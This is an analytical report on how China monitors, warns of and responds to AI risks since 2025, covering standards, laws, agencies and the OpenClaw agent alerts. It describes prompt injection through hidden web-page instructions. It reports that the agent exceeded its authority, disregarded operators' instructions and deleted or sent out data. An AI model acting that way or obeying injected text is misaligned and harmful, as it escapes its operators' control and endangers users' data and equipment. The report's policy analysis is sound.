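# How China monitors, warns of and responds to AI risks since 2025

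## What the Politburo asked for in April 2025, and who has to carry it out

China has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI). It governs AI through a cybersecurity law, rules for particular kinds of service, technical standards and policy documents. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, data and cybersecurity, is the main supervisor of AI services open to the public. In early 2025, the most developed of these rules applied before a service went online. Since August 2023, providers of public generative AI services that could sway public opinion have had to assess the safety of each service and file the service with the CAC.

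On 25 April 2025, Xi Jinping, general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, called for systems to monitor AI technology, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies. He was speaking to the Politburo, the Party's 24 most senior officials, and did not name the ministries that would have to build these systems. The new systems would have to fit into a national emergency system that the Party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, had overhauled two months before.

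### The study session and the weight it carries

Xi spoke at a "collective study session", a meeting at which the Politburo hears an expert lecture on one subject, discusses it and listens to a speech by the general secretary. The Politburo holds these sessions roughly every six weeks. This was only the second on AI, after one in October 2018, and the lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a computer vision specialist from Xi'an Jiaotong University. The public knows about the session from the official summary, or readout, by the state news agency Xinhua, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

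A study session has no legal force, but it carries weight within the Party hierarchy because the officials who draft rules and budgets learn from it what the general secretary wants. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, Party staff may spend months preparing a session, with up to three dress rehearsals for the lecturer, and the session usually formalizes and publicizes a view the leader already holds. New policy seldom starts there, but ministries do adopt the language afterwards. In 2021, for example, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) quoted a 2019 session in its guidance on blockchain.

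Most of the Politburo's April 2025 readout is about chips, basic research, data, industrial uses and talent, but one paragraph covers risk. In it, Xi spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges", told officials to speed up work on laws, policies, application norms and ethical criteria, and asked them to "construct systems for technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response". The stated purpose was to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable.

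Only part of this was new, according to Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety. They noted in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments by China specialists, that the slogan "safe, reliable, and controllable" goes back to the 2018 session and that ethics guidelines of 2021 had already referred to mechanisms like the three systems. But the leadership had never before called AI risks unprecedented, and it rarely gives safety more than a sentence or two in a document of this rank. The Party's Third Plenum of July 2024, a meeting of its Central Committee, had called only for "oversight systems to ensure AI safety", in the wording of Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China.

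The specialists disagreed about what would follow. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment expected regulation soon. Wagner and Zhou were less sure, because the standards bodies might just continue with the detailed work plans they already had. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck mainly by the continuity with earlier messages and the lack of any mention of language models, AI agents or artificial general intelligence.

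Toner's point matters to anyone who has to carry out the instruction, because Xi named no scenario. His sentence would cover a system that detects banned political content from a chatbot as well as one that detects a model able to help design a pathogen, so an official could build only the first and still report progress.

### What the three systems would have to do

Technology monitoring means gathering evidence about AI systems often enough to notice when something changes. The phrase doesn't specify what to monitor, which could be the text a chatbot gives its users, the traffic on a network where AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and accounts) are at work, or the abilities of a new model. These require, respectively, filters and logs at the provider, sensors on the network, and repeated tests of the model. Agents are especially hard to monitor. In Xinhua's *AI越界警示*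 (2026), a commentary on AI systems that overstep their limits, Hu Naying of the government-affiliated China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) explained that an agent's abnormal acts can hide among many normal ones, and its final answer may reveal nothing. A single test before launch also misses changes that occur when the developer updates the model, connects new tools or widens its permissions. The state also needs a legal right to see the relevant records. Without it, the state learns only what companies volunteer or what becomes public.

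Turning evidence into a warning requires a threshold above which the responsible office must issue one, the authority for that office to do so, and recipients who know what to do next. If a popular agent program leaks passwords, for example, a notice helps a hospital that runs the program only if it arrives quickly and identifies the affected versions and the setting to change.

Emergency response starts when harm has occurred or is close. Somebody must decide whether an event counts as an incident and how serious it is, the company must report it, and one authority must take command. That authority needs the power and technical means to stop the harm, for instance by suspending a service or revoking an agent's access to accounts. This is fairly straightforward for a service that runs on one company's servers. It is much harder for an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained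 parameters so anyone can run it. The developer cannot recall the copies, so responders have to work through the people and networks that use them.

### Which documents bind whom

Whether any of this is binding depends on the type of document it appears in. China governs AI through both binding and voluntary documents, which often have similar titles and nearly identical wording.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Effect on a company | Example |
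|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding, with the widest range of penalties | Cybersecurity Law; Emergency Response Law |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Binding, subordinate to laws | Network Data Security Management Regulations |
| Departmental measure | A ministry or a body such as the CAC, alone or jointly | Binding, but needs a basis in higher law; limited penalties of its own | Interim Measures for generative AI services (2023) |
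| Mandatory national standard (prefix GB) | State standards authorities | Binding technical requirement | GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content |
| Recommended national standard (prefix GB/T) | State standards authorities | Voluntary, unless a rule or a contract makes it a condition | GB/T 45654-2025, on the security of generative AI services |
| Practice guideline | A standards committee | Advice | 2025 guideline on emergency response for generative AI services |

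Only the "/T" in its code distinguishes a recommended national standard from a mandatory one. Providers may not offer a product or service that falls short of a mandatory standard. Recommended standards are formally voluntary, but companies may still have reason to follow them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes GB/T 45654-2025 as turning the broad aims of the 2023 Interim Measures into concrete test criteria. A company that wants the CAC to accept its safety assessment has an obvious reason to meet those criteria. A practice guideline creates a similar but weaker incentive. It shows what the authorities regard as competent behaviour, but companies face no penalty for departing from it.

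Policy documents are not part of this hierarchy. A State Council "opinion" or a speech by Xi directs officials, who may then write rules for companies. Companies have no obligations under either until officials write those rules.

### The phrase from one document to the next

Within four months, the State Council had included Xi's three systems in its "AI+" Opinions, a plan for spreading AI through the economy. The Opinions are dated 21 August 2025 and were published on 26 August. Item 14 of *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025) keeps Xi's wording almost unchanged but uses a different verb: officials are to "establish and improve" (建立健全) systems for AI technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. It also calls for government guidance combined with industry self-discipline, and for management by category and grade.

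The verb does not show that something already exists to be improved, because the State Council used the same pair of verbs in the same document for a scheme to reward open-source contributions. Item 14's lack of detail is more informative. It contains no date, no measure of completion and no responsible agency, whereas the Opinions want new smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning ministry, coordinates the whole programme, whose success will presumably be judged on adoption first.

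The same series of policy statements includes the State Council Information Office's May 2025 white paper on national security, *新时代的中国国家安全* (2025), and the five-year plan for 2026–2030, which is the first to include AI safety, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026).

In October 2025 the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law to add language on AI risk monitoring, assessment and security oversight, as Zhang and colleagues record. This is the highest legal rank that any part of the Politburo's call has reached. The new provision sets out what the state will support and strengthen, but it does not by itself specify what a provider must monitor or whom it must warn.

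Xi returned to the subject on 17 July 2026, in his keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai (Xinhua, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance*, 2026). He spoke of promoting the construction (推动构建) of a system that would now have four parts: laws and regulations, technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response (Xinhua, *强化风险意识 确保安全可控*, 2026). He tied it to keeping AI under human control at all times.

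Two months later, in September 2026, the same words appeared in principle 1.5 of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260 is the national standards committee for cybersecurity, and the Framework is its non-binding guide to AI risks and countermeasures, written under the CAC's guidance. Seventeen months after the Politburo session, the wording in the regulator's reference document was still "promoting" the construction of the system.

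The wording alone is weak evidence that nobody has built the system. TC260 copied it from a speech on global governance, where promoting a system may well mean encouraging other countries to join it, and the preceding sentence in principle 1.5 is about international consensus. Hu's commentary of 28 October 2026 is better evidence, because it discusses particular parts of the system. She credited China with a foundation of safety assessments, standards and industry practice, but wrote that evaluation methods still needed work for research and testing, for high-risk autonomous abilities and for continuous monitoring after deployment. She also urged improvements to the mechanisms for reporting incidents, notifying others of risks and handling both. Hu is deputy head of safety governance at CAICT's AI institute, and Xinhua published her piece, so this criticism comes from well inside the state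 system. She describes a partly built system, which is probably about right.

### The emergency system onto which AI was added

China already had an emergency management framework that it could apply to AI. The framework dates from the early 2000s and covers disasters of every kind. At its centre is the Emergency Response Law, which the legislature passed in 2007 and revised in 2024. Zhang and colleagues summarise the law's four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery and rebuilding. Xi's three systems cover the second and third phases. He left prevention to the laws and norms in the first half of his sentence and did not mention recovery, which includes finding out what went wrong.

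Below the law stands the National Overall Emergency Response Plan. The Party's Central Committee and the State Council released a new version on 25 February 2025, the first in nearly twenty years, as Peking University's urban governance institute noted in *人工智能赋能应急管理体系和能力，筑牢国家安全发展防线* (2025). The plan covers sudden events that cause or may cause serious harm to society and call for emergency measures. It sorts them into four types: natural disasters, accidents, public health events and public security events. The text, as printed in Zhengzhou Daily (2025), follows the four phases:

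- For prevention, local authorities from county level upwards survey, assess and register sources of danger.
- For monitoring and warning, they pool data and look for early signs of trouble. Warnings have four levels, marked red, orange, yellow and blue from the most to the least severe, and each must state the type of danger, the area likely to be affected and the precautions that the public should take.
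- For response, the organisation involved must act at once and report truthfully to the local authorities. Provincial leaders normally command the response to the two highest grades of event, city leaders the third and county leaders the lowest. The central authorities can set up a national command body when they need one.
- For recovery, the authorities investigate. After an event of the highest grade, a central team must establish causes and responsibility and report to the Party leadership and the State Council.

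The plan mentions AI safety (人工智能安全) once, as the last item in a long list of things that localities and departments should monitor, after weather, earthquakes, infectious disease, food and drug safety, unusual financial movements and network data security. The plan does not include it among the types of emergency.

This entry shows that since February 2025 officials have had an instruction, from the highest level, to include AI when they look for early signs of an emergency. Zhang and colleagues argue that AI's place beside earthquakes and epidemics also shows that Chinese authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks, meaning deaths or losses on the scale of a major natural disaster. The authorities may well be, but the list does not prove it, because it also includes crop pests and crowd movement.

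Because the plan does not list AI among its types of emergency, officials would have to classify an AI event as something else, most naturally as a cybersecurity, network data security or information security incident, all of which the plan counts as accidents. The warning procedure also fits AI badly. Under the plan, a government declares that an area has entered a warning period, and it can then move people, close premises or suspend work there. A flaw in a model that millions of people use through the internet is not confined to one area. Under a more promising clause, officials should raise the level of response decisively for extreme events of low probability and high risk, without waiting for them to meet the ordinary criteria. A serious AI emergency without precedent could fall under that clause if those in charge recognised it as such an event.

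### Who does what

The CAC has the largest share of this work. It supervises public AI services and, under the emergency plan, coordinates the handling of cybersecurity, network data security and information security incidents, including any AI incident that officials place in one of those three classes. The plan uses the CAC's Party name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. A translator's note to MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) confirms that the two are the same organisation.

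MIIT, which regulates telecoms and industry, runs its own channel for reporting software vulnerabilities, so it may learn of a technical flaw before the CAC does. The emergency plan gives it only supporting tasks, such as keeping communications running and helping to secure supplies.

The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, coordinates the response to major public security events, including crime and terrorism. If a person uses AI to commit an attack, the case goes to the police, whatever the CAC does about the service involved. The police also enforce the Cybersecurity Law alongside the CAC and the telecoms regulator.

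The emergency plan does not name the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence and security service, which is responsible for foreign intelligence, counterintelligence and political security. But its minister, Chen Yixin, has written about AI risks. etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰，促建立並完善安監平台* (2026) reported in September 2026 on an article in which he called for stronger risk detection and warning, a platform for AI safety supervision and regular guidance on precautions. He listed six risks, in this order: threats to political security, cyberattack, leaks of secrets, technological monopoly, disruption of social governance and changes in warfare. He did not list loss of human control separately.

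The Ministry of Emergency Management has no specific AI task. It directs the response to natural disasters and workplace accidents, and checks that other bodies' emergency plans fit together. It would probably handle a factory injury caused by an AI-controlled machine as a workplace accident.

Two technical bodies support the regulators. TC260 writes most of the standards and guidelines on AI safety but cannot punish anyone for ignoring them. CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre, monitors networks and publishes security alerts. According to Zhang and colleagues, it also has some experience with AI policy, because it published the earlier versions of the Framework jointly with TC260.

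Under this arrangement, the type of harm determines which agency is responsible, whatever technology caused it. This works fairly well when the harm is obvious. The CAC handles a leak of user data from a chatbot, and the National Health Commission handles a disease outbreak, even if a language model helped someone start it. Where types overlap, officials should analyse the case and coordinate under the plan. Responsibility is least clear when a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability but nobody has yet been harmed. A test result is hardly a sudden event, so it doesn't fall under any type of emergency and has no coordinating agency. Only the monitoring clause applies, and it covers all localities and departments.

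## Monitoring AI services and issuing warnings

The companies that run AI services in China do most of the monitoring themselves. The state learns about a service from its provider's filing and later reports, and from inspections. It also monitors networks and collects reports of software flaws. This technical work led to the warnings of early 2026 about the OpenClaw agent, the clearest case so far of official alerts about an AI product. Companies look mostly for prohibited content, while the state's technical bodies look mostly for ways to break into a computer.

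### What the CAC learns from a filing

The CAC learns through filing who offers generative AI to the public and what each company found when it assessed its own service. Since 1 November 2025, the reference for that assessment has been GB/T 45654-2025, the recommended national standard on generative AI service security. Its introduction lists support for filing among its purposes. The standard is also meant for regulators and outside evaluators, so CAC staff could repeat a company's tests with their own questions.

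The standards authorities published the standard on 25 April 2025, the day of the Politburo session, so the drafters had finished before Xi's instruction became public. They developed it from a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024, according to *Cybersecurity Technology*, an English edition of the standard by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CNCERT/CC and several AI companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, helped to draft the standard, whose tests the companies' own services have to pass. A research institute of the Ministry of Public Security also took part.

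An appendix to the standard lists 31 risks in five groups. To assess a service, the provider first writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers every risk and every language and medium the service offers. It then updates the bank at least once a month. The minimum number of questions depends on the risk:

| Group | Number of risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum for the group |
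|---|---|---|---|
| Content contrary to "core socialist values", such as subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and false information | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, region or sex | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as breach of intellectual property or trade secrets | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Harm to other people's rights, such as health, reputation and privacy | 7 | 20 | 140 |
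| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medicine or finance | 2 | 20 | 40 |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions. Three quarters of these (850) concern discrimination or content contrary to core socialist values. The provider decides how to distribute the remaining 870 questions needed to reach 2,000.

An evaluator then draws at least 1,000 questions at random, puts them to the model and has people judge the answers. The evaluator makes another draw of at least 1,000 and uses keyword filters and classifiers (models that sort text into categories) to judge those answers. In both tests, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

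Two smaller banks, of at least 500 questions each, measure refusals. One contains questions that the model ought to refuse, and need only cover the 17 risks that involve discrimination or content contrary to core socialist values. The model should refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of 300 or more. The other bank contains acceptable questions on delicate subjects, including China's political system, religion, history, and heroes and martyrs. The model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of these, so a company cannot pass with a chatbot that refuses to discuss politics.

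All these thresholds apply to the sample as a whole, so a service can fail one subject completely and still pass. For example, terrorism and extremism together count as a single risk. If the provider writes only the minimum of 50 questions on it, a random sample of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 will include about 25 of them. A model that answers all 25 badly fails 2.5 per cent of the sample, and the limit is 10 per cent. The refusal test has the same weakness, because the minimum of 20 questions on a subject in a bank of 500 comes to about 12 in a sample of 300, or 4 per cent, and the limit is 5 per cent. A regulator would notice such a failure in the detailed results but not in the pass rates alone.

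Judging by these numbers, the standard is aimed almost entirely at content. All 31 risks are properties of training data or generated material. None concerns what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, or what an agent does with its tools. An evaluator could file a question about making a pathogen under terrorism or harm to health, but nothing requires the provider to write one, and the standard includes no test specifically for dangerous capabilities.

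The 90 per cent threshold also carries more weight than the question bank sizes and the two refusal thresholds, because it is in the main text and they are in an appendix that is for information only. CSET found it unclear how far the authorities could enforce the stricter parts of this voluntary standard, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies and how quickly they replace their models. Enforcement is probably less uncertain before launch, when a company needs the CAC to accept its filing, than a year later.

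Filing also tells the CAC nothing about a model that a developer has trained but not released, or uses only for its own research.

### What the provider watches once the service is running

Under the standard, the provider should check user inputs after launch, using keyword lists, classifiers or similar tools. It should also publish a rule for suspending users who enter unlawful or harmful material several times in a row, or a certain number of times in one day. The provider should update the keyword list every week and keep at least 10,000 entries in it, but the list needs to cover only the same 17 risks as the bank of questions the model should refuse. The provider should also monitor inputs continuously for attacks on the model, such as attempts to insert hidden instructions or extract data.

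The text is looser about outputs. It expressly calls for a filter on generated content only where the model runs on a phone or other device. A security module there should screen the output and keep logs, which the device can upload when it has a connection or export locally. The provider of an online service should have "regular" means of monitoring and evaluation, and should correct the problems it finds by further training. It should also employ monitoring staff in proportion to the size of the service. A note's examples of their duties include keeping up with national policy and collecting and analysing third-party complaints, but not watching for unexpected behaviour by the model.

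Under the appendix on evaluation, the evaluator tests for prohibited content by running a couple of thousand questions and calculating a rate. To assess monitoring for attacks on the model, the evaluator only checks whether the company has a monitoring policy, a detection plan and some logs, so a company with all three would pass even if its detector worked poorly.

Under the security duties, the provider should regularly audit its code, look for back doors in the model and keep the training environment separate from the one that serves users. These precautions are sensible and will help a company catch some problems that no question bank would reveal, but an outsider cannot tell from the assessment how well they work.

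When the provider makes an important update, it should repeat the safety assessment, which it organises itself. The standard contains no instruction to send the result to the CAC or to pass on what the provider's monitoring finds between assessments, so under the standard alone, the best evidence about a running service would stay inside the company.

The standard also doesn't require providers to record which tools an agent called, whose permissions it used, and what it changed, though a careful company might do so anyway. Such a record is the useful evidence for an agent, but the standard defines a generative AI service by the content it produces for the public, such as text, pictures, audio or video.

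### What the amended Cybersecurity Law adds

China's legislature adopted an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Shortly before the vote, Wang Xiang, a spokesman for the legislature's legal affairs commission, presented the amendment as a way to strengthen the monitoring and regulation of AI security risks, according to China Daily's *Nation to update cyber law to strengthen AI oversight* (2025).

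Article 20 of the *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (CSET translation, 2026) is the law's AI provision. Under it, the state "strengthens risk monitoring and assessment as well as security supervision". The same sentence also covers state support for basic research, algorithms, training data and computing power. The article is in a chapter on support and promotion, and it doesn't specify which agency is responsible or how often monitoring should take place.

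So Article 20 creates no duty for a provider. The law's penalty clauses support this reading. Articles 61 to 69 set fines for many failures, from missing security logs to the sale of uncertified equipment, and none of them mentions Article 20. The Library of Congress' summary of the amendment, *China* (2026), puts state support for AI development first among the amendment's effects. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan, whose name also appears among the drafters of GB/T 45654, described Article 20 as setting out a stance of attending to both development and security, and an approach to governing risk.

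The article may still prove useful because it gives the CAC and the other ministries a legal basis for binding measures on AI risk monitoring, if they choose to use it.

In the meantime, the duties that bind AI companies come from older, more general articles. These apply to every "network operator", which in Chinese law means anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one. Article 23 requires operators to monitor and record network operations and security incidents, and to keep the logs for at least six months. Fines start at 10,000 yuan and can reach 10 million yuan (about US$1.5 million) if the failure has exceptionally severe consequences. Because the duty covers the network, a company could comply in full and know nothing about changes in its model's behaviour.

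The CAC's power to inspect is also defined in general terms. Article 51 requires operators to cooperate with lawful inspections by the CAC and other departments. Article 58 allows departments at provincial level or above to summon the head of a company when they discover a relatively significant security risk or an incident, and the company must then correct the problem. Inspectors could use the evaluation appendix of GB/T 45654 as a checklist for AI services. It covers training records, attack logs, complaint files and an interview with the monitoring staff.

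The law is much more demanding for critical information infrastructure, meaning networks and systems whose failure would seriously harm national security, the economy or the public. The CAC can arrange spot checks of these systems and bring in outside firms to test them. Their operators must test their own security at least once a year and submit the results. If the authorities classified a very large AI service this way, they would get a yearly report on it without new legislation. The report would cover network security, but the law doesn't require operators to test a model's abilities.

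### What the state can see for itself

CNCERT/CC collects its evidence from the network. It has had a role in the telecoms sector since at least 2009, when MIIT's measures on sharing internet security information made it responsible for gathering, analysing and publishing such information. Telecoms operators, provincial communications authorities and the bodies that run internet domain names must all supply this information. Under MIIT's 2017 measures on threats to the public internet, the system monitors for addresses and websites that attackers use, malicious programs, security weaknesses and incidents.

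Problems with an AI system show up in network monitoring data when they resemble ordinary network problems. For example, older versions of the AI agent OpenClaw accepted connections from anywhere on the internet by default, so anyone who scanned the network could find them. Shanghai Jian Qiao University's notice *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示* cited public monitoring data that put the number of exposed installations at more than 340,000 worldwide. The same scan would not show what the agents were doing on those machines. A network sensor also would not normally distinguish a chatbot session used to plan an attack from a harmless one.

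Reports of software flaws are the other main source. Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law requires providers of network products and services who discover "security defects, vulnerabilities, or other risks" in them to act at once, tell users promptly and report to the responsible departments. Providers that fail to do so face a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan if they refuse to correct the failure or if it causes harm, and more if the consequences are severe.

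MIIT runs the database most relevant to the OpenClaw case. English-language reports call it the National Vulnerability Database (NVDB), though its Chinese name describes a platform for sharing information on threats and vulnerabilities. It can use information from software companies, cybersecurity firms and the operators of other platforms that collect vulnerability reports.

A vulnerability database works best for defects that somebody can reproduce in a particular version of a program and the developer can patch. Many flaws in AI products are of this kind, such as a plugin that exposes passwords. The database is poorly suited to recording a model's tendency to misread instructions, because the tendency varies from one attempt to the next and no single patch removes it. The words "other risks" in Article 24 look wide enough to include such a tendency, but it is unclear whether regulators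 would read them that way. A company that wanted to stay silent could argue that they refer only to security holes.

Open-source software is also difficult to monitor because Article 24 requires the provider to report, and a program that volunteers write and users install themselves may have no company in China responsible for it. The authorities then depend on security researchers and their own searches.

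### Four colours and who may use them

The National Cybersecurity Incident Emergency Plan governs how such findings become formal warnings. The CAC circulated it to governments at all levels in January 2017 and published it on 27 June, according to *National Cybersecurity Emergency Response Plan Released Publicly*, a notice by USITO, an association of American technology companies in China. The plan's warning scale has four colours, from red down to blue (Reuters, 2017), the same as in the National Overall Emergency Response Plan.

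Each colour corresponds to one of the four grades of cybersecurity incident. In the Shanghai municipal government's *Emergency Response Plan of the Shanghai Municipality for Network Security Incidents* (2019), red stands for an extremely serious incident that has occurred or may occur, and blue for a general one. A colour is thus a forecast of how serious an incident would be. Officials can make that forecast fairly well for a computer worm because they have seen worms before, but they have much less evidence to use for a new kind of AI agent.

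The authority to issue warnings comes from the Cybersecurity Law. Under Article 53, the CAC coordinates monitoring and warning and is responsible for the uniform release of the information. Article 54 requires the departments in charge of critical information infrastructure to run warning systems for their own industries. When the risk of an incident rises, Article 56 requires the relevant departments at provincial level or above to warn the public and announce protective measures. They must act within "prescribed authorities and procedures", so the law doesn't specify which office handles each warning colour. That is left to the emergency plans, and local governments have written their own. The 2023 plan for Baoqing county, in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang, has sections on assessing, issuing and lifting warnings.

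Recipients' duties depend on who they are and on the warning level. Under Article 56, the authorities can require departments, institutions and staff to collect and report information promptly and to watch the risk more closely, while specialists estimate how likely an incident is and how far it would spread. The plan for Guangyuan, a city in Sichuan province, has separate procedures for red and orange warnings and a joint one for yellow and blue. A company's most important duty comes from Article 27, which requires network operators to deal promptly with vulnerabilities, viruses, attacks and intrusions, whether or not anyone has issued a warning. But once a public notice has named a flaw and its remedy, a company that did nothing would find it hard to claim it didn't know about the flaw.

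The 2017 plan still seems to be in force. Baoqing county cited it as a basis for its own plan in September 2023, and no successor appears to have come out since, though one may be coming. A 2026 notice by Shanghai's emergency management bureau says a new national programme for revising emergency plans is fully under way, and tells the city's departments to review specialised plans more than two years old. The 2017 plan predates every public generative AI service, so a revision would be the natural place to define the purpose of AI warnings.

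AI providers spend most of their monitoring effort on content, but the cybersecurity plans largely leave content out. Cangxi county's trial plan, which draws on the national one, counts harmful content as a type of cybersecurity incident but leaves the response to a separate plan. Officials therefore designed the public colour scale for risks other than those on which companies gather the most evidence.

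### The OpenClaw alerts of early 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people install on their own computers and direct in ordinary language. It first appeared in November 2025 and was previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot. It needs broad permissions to carry out tasks by itself, such as permission to run system commands, read files, call outside services and install extensions. Chinese users nicknamed it "the lobster", after its logo.

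MIIT's vulnerability platform issued the first alert about OpenClaw on 5 February 2026, about three months after the program's release. The platform had found that installations with default or improper settings were at higher risk of cyberattacks and data leaks, the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported.

Use of OpenClaw kept growing, and by the time CNCERT/CC issued its own alert on the evening of 10 March, all the major Chinese cloud platforms offered one-click installation. The alert called the default security settings "extremely fragile", in China Daily's (2026) translation, and warned that an attacker who got in could take over the whole computer. According to TechNode's *China cyber emergency center flags security risks in AI agent OpenClaw* (2026), the alert also listed stolen credentials, accidental deletion of data, malicious plugins, and several medium- and high-severity flaws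 that were already public. Another danger it listed was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page follows them and gives away sensitive information (The Hacker News, 2026).

Practical advice came a day later. On 11 March, MIIT's platform published "six dos and six don'ts", which it had worked out with agent providers, security firms and operators of vulnerability-collection platforms. Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) summarised the general points, among them to install official updates, keep the program away from the open internet as far as possible and give it only the permissions it needs. The full text, which the news site Huanqiu reprinted, goes through the program's typical uses one by one:

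- An office that connects OpenClaw to its internal systems should put it on a separate part of the network, away from critical production systems. It should test the agent first and keep complete logs of what the agent does.
- A software or maintenance team should preferably run it in a virtual machine or sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the computer. It should never grant administrator rights. It should also draw up a list of forbidden commands and have a person approve important operations.

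The platform gave personal assistants and financial trading sections of their own.

By 13 March, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Center had separately warned industrial companies about the OpenClaw agent (GMT8 Press, *National Industrial Information Security Development Research Center*, 2026). On 22 March, CNCERT/CC and the Cyberspace Security Association of China released longer guidelines for individual users, companies, cloud providers and developers (Cui, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*, 2026).

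CNCERT/CC pointed to the surge in OpenClaw downloads, and Liao and Chen (2026), in *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*, reported that improper installation and use had already caused serious security problems. The alerts seem to have had much the same trigger as those for any popular program with published flaws, rather than a single disaster. None of the notices seems to have carried a colour-coded warning level. They were risk alerts and recommendations, which a technical body can issue without first deciding what grade of incident to expect.

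Most of the dangers in these notices were software flaws, careless settings, or attacks that exploit them. The notices also mentioned dangers from the agent's own behaviour, more prominently as they became more specialised. CNCERT/CC mentioned accidental deletion. Shanghai Jian Qiao University's notice to its users listed "hallucination and misoperation" as a separate risk, warning that the agent may ignore or misunderstand an instruction and delete or send out important data, especially when it runs on a small or outdated model.

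The industrial notice gave the strongest warning. According to the text on Huanqiu, OpenClaw could easily exceed its authority, disregard an operator's legitimate instructions and issue wrong commands of its own accord, which could stop production lines, wreck equipment and cause workplace accidents. This nearly describes an AI system outside human control. But the notice attributes the behavior to an inherent defect in how the program manages permissions, so its first remedy is to withhold system-level permissions. That is good advice for a factory manager, though it doesn't help anyone find out how often agents disregard their operators, or whether the next version does so more.

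The March alerts worked fairly well as warnings. Usable instructions for different types of user followed within a day. Reaching those users was harder. People who install an agent themselves do not appear in any filing, so the state had no list of them and had to rely on the news media, the social network WeChat and institutions that passed the message on. The cloud platforms were better placed to reach users, because they presumably knew which of their customers had used the one-click installation.

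The notices were advisory, although companies still had a general duty under Article 27 to deal with known flaws. *OpenClaw Usage Surges, UGM Expert Warns of Data Security Risks* (2026), an article from Universitas Gadjah Mada in Indonesia, mentions reports that China banned government bodies, state-owned companies and major banks from installing the agent on office devices. If this second-hand account is accurate, the strictest measure against OpenClaw relied on the state's control over its own offices, banks and companies rather than the warning system.

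## Deciding what counts as an AI incident and how serious it is

When monitoring finds a problem, the provider must decide whether it is an incident and, if so, which of four grades applies: general, relatively major, major or particularly major. Companies are legally required to report incidents of the upper three grades to the authorities, but not general ones.

Two documents from September 2025 are relevant to this decision. TC260's practice guideline on emergency response for generative AI services is advisory. The CAC's National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures have been binding since 1 November 2025 and include an annex for grading incidents with numerical thresholds. Both documents draw on GB/T 20986-2023, a recommended national standard for classifying and grading cybersecurity incidents, so they share much of their vocabulary. The guideline starts from what can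 go wrong with an AI service, while the Measures start from damage to a network or what is on it. This difference matters a good deal when a chatbot spreads a false alarm, but hardly at all for a data leak.

### The ten categories in TC260's guideline

TC260 opened a draft of the guideline for comment on 18 December 2024 and adopted the final version on 15 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. TC260 released the text a week later. The guideline is for both providers and the government departments that handle incidents, so a company and its regulator can describe an event in the same terms.

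The guideline sorts incidents into ten categories, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). Zhang and colleagues trace these to the standard GB/T 20986-2023. The table applies the standard's categories to AI services. Its examples for network attacks, data security and content follow AI Safety in China's account of the guideline, and the rest are hypothetical.

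| Category | Example in an AI service | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious programs | Ransomware locks the servers that run a chatbot | Data and systems |
| Network attacks | An attacker tampers with the model or floods the service with requests until it stops | Data and systems |
| Data security | Users' data leaks, or someone poisons the training data | Data and systems |
| Information content | A chatbot spreads unlawful or harmful information | Content |
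| Equipment and facility failure | Cooling fails in a data centre and the service shuts down | Data and systems |
| Operating violations | An engineer misuses administrator rights or runs the wrong command | Data and systems |
| Security hazards | A wrong setting leaves the model's control page open to the internet | Data and systems |
| Abnormal behaviour | Logins or network traffic suddenly depart from the usual pattern | Data and systems |
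| Force majeure | A flood cuts power to the servers | Outside events |
| Other | Anything that fits none of the above | Unspecified |

One of the standard's categories concerns content and seven concern the security of data and systems. None is specifically for a model's own unintended behaviour. The standard uses "abnormal behaviour" to mean irregular access and traffic on a network, not an agent ignoring its instructions. "Operating violations" covers mistakes as well as deliberate abuse, but it was written with staff in mind, not software that chooses its own actions.

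A provider can still find a category for almost any harmful act by an AI system, because it can classify the act by its result. If an agent sends a confidential file to the wrong person, that is a data security incident, but the category doesn't show that nobody told the agent to send the file. An official could not learn how often agents act against instructions by counting the incidents in each category. Somebody would have to read the companies' descriptions of the causes, which would work only if those descriptions were good.

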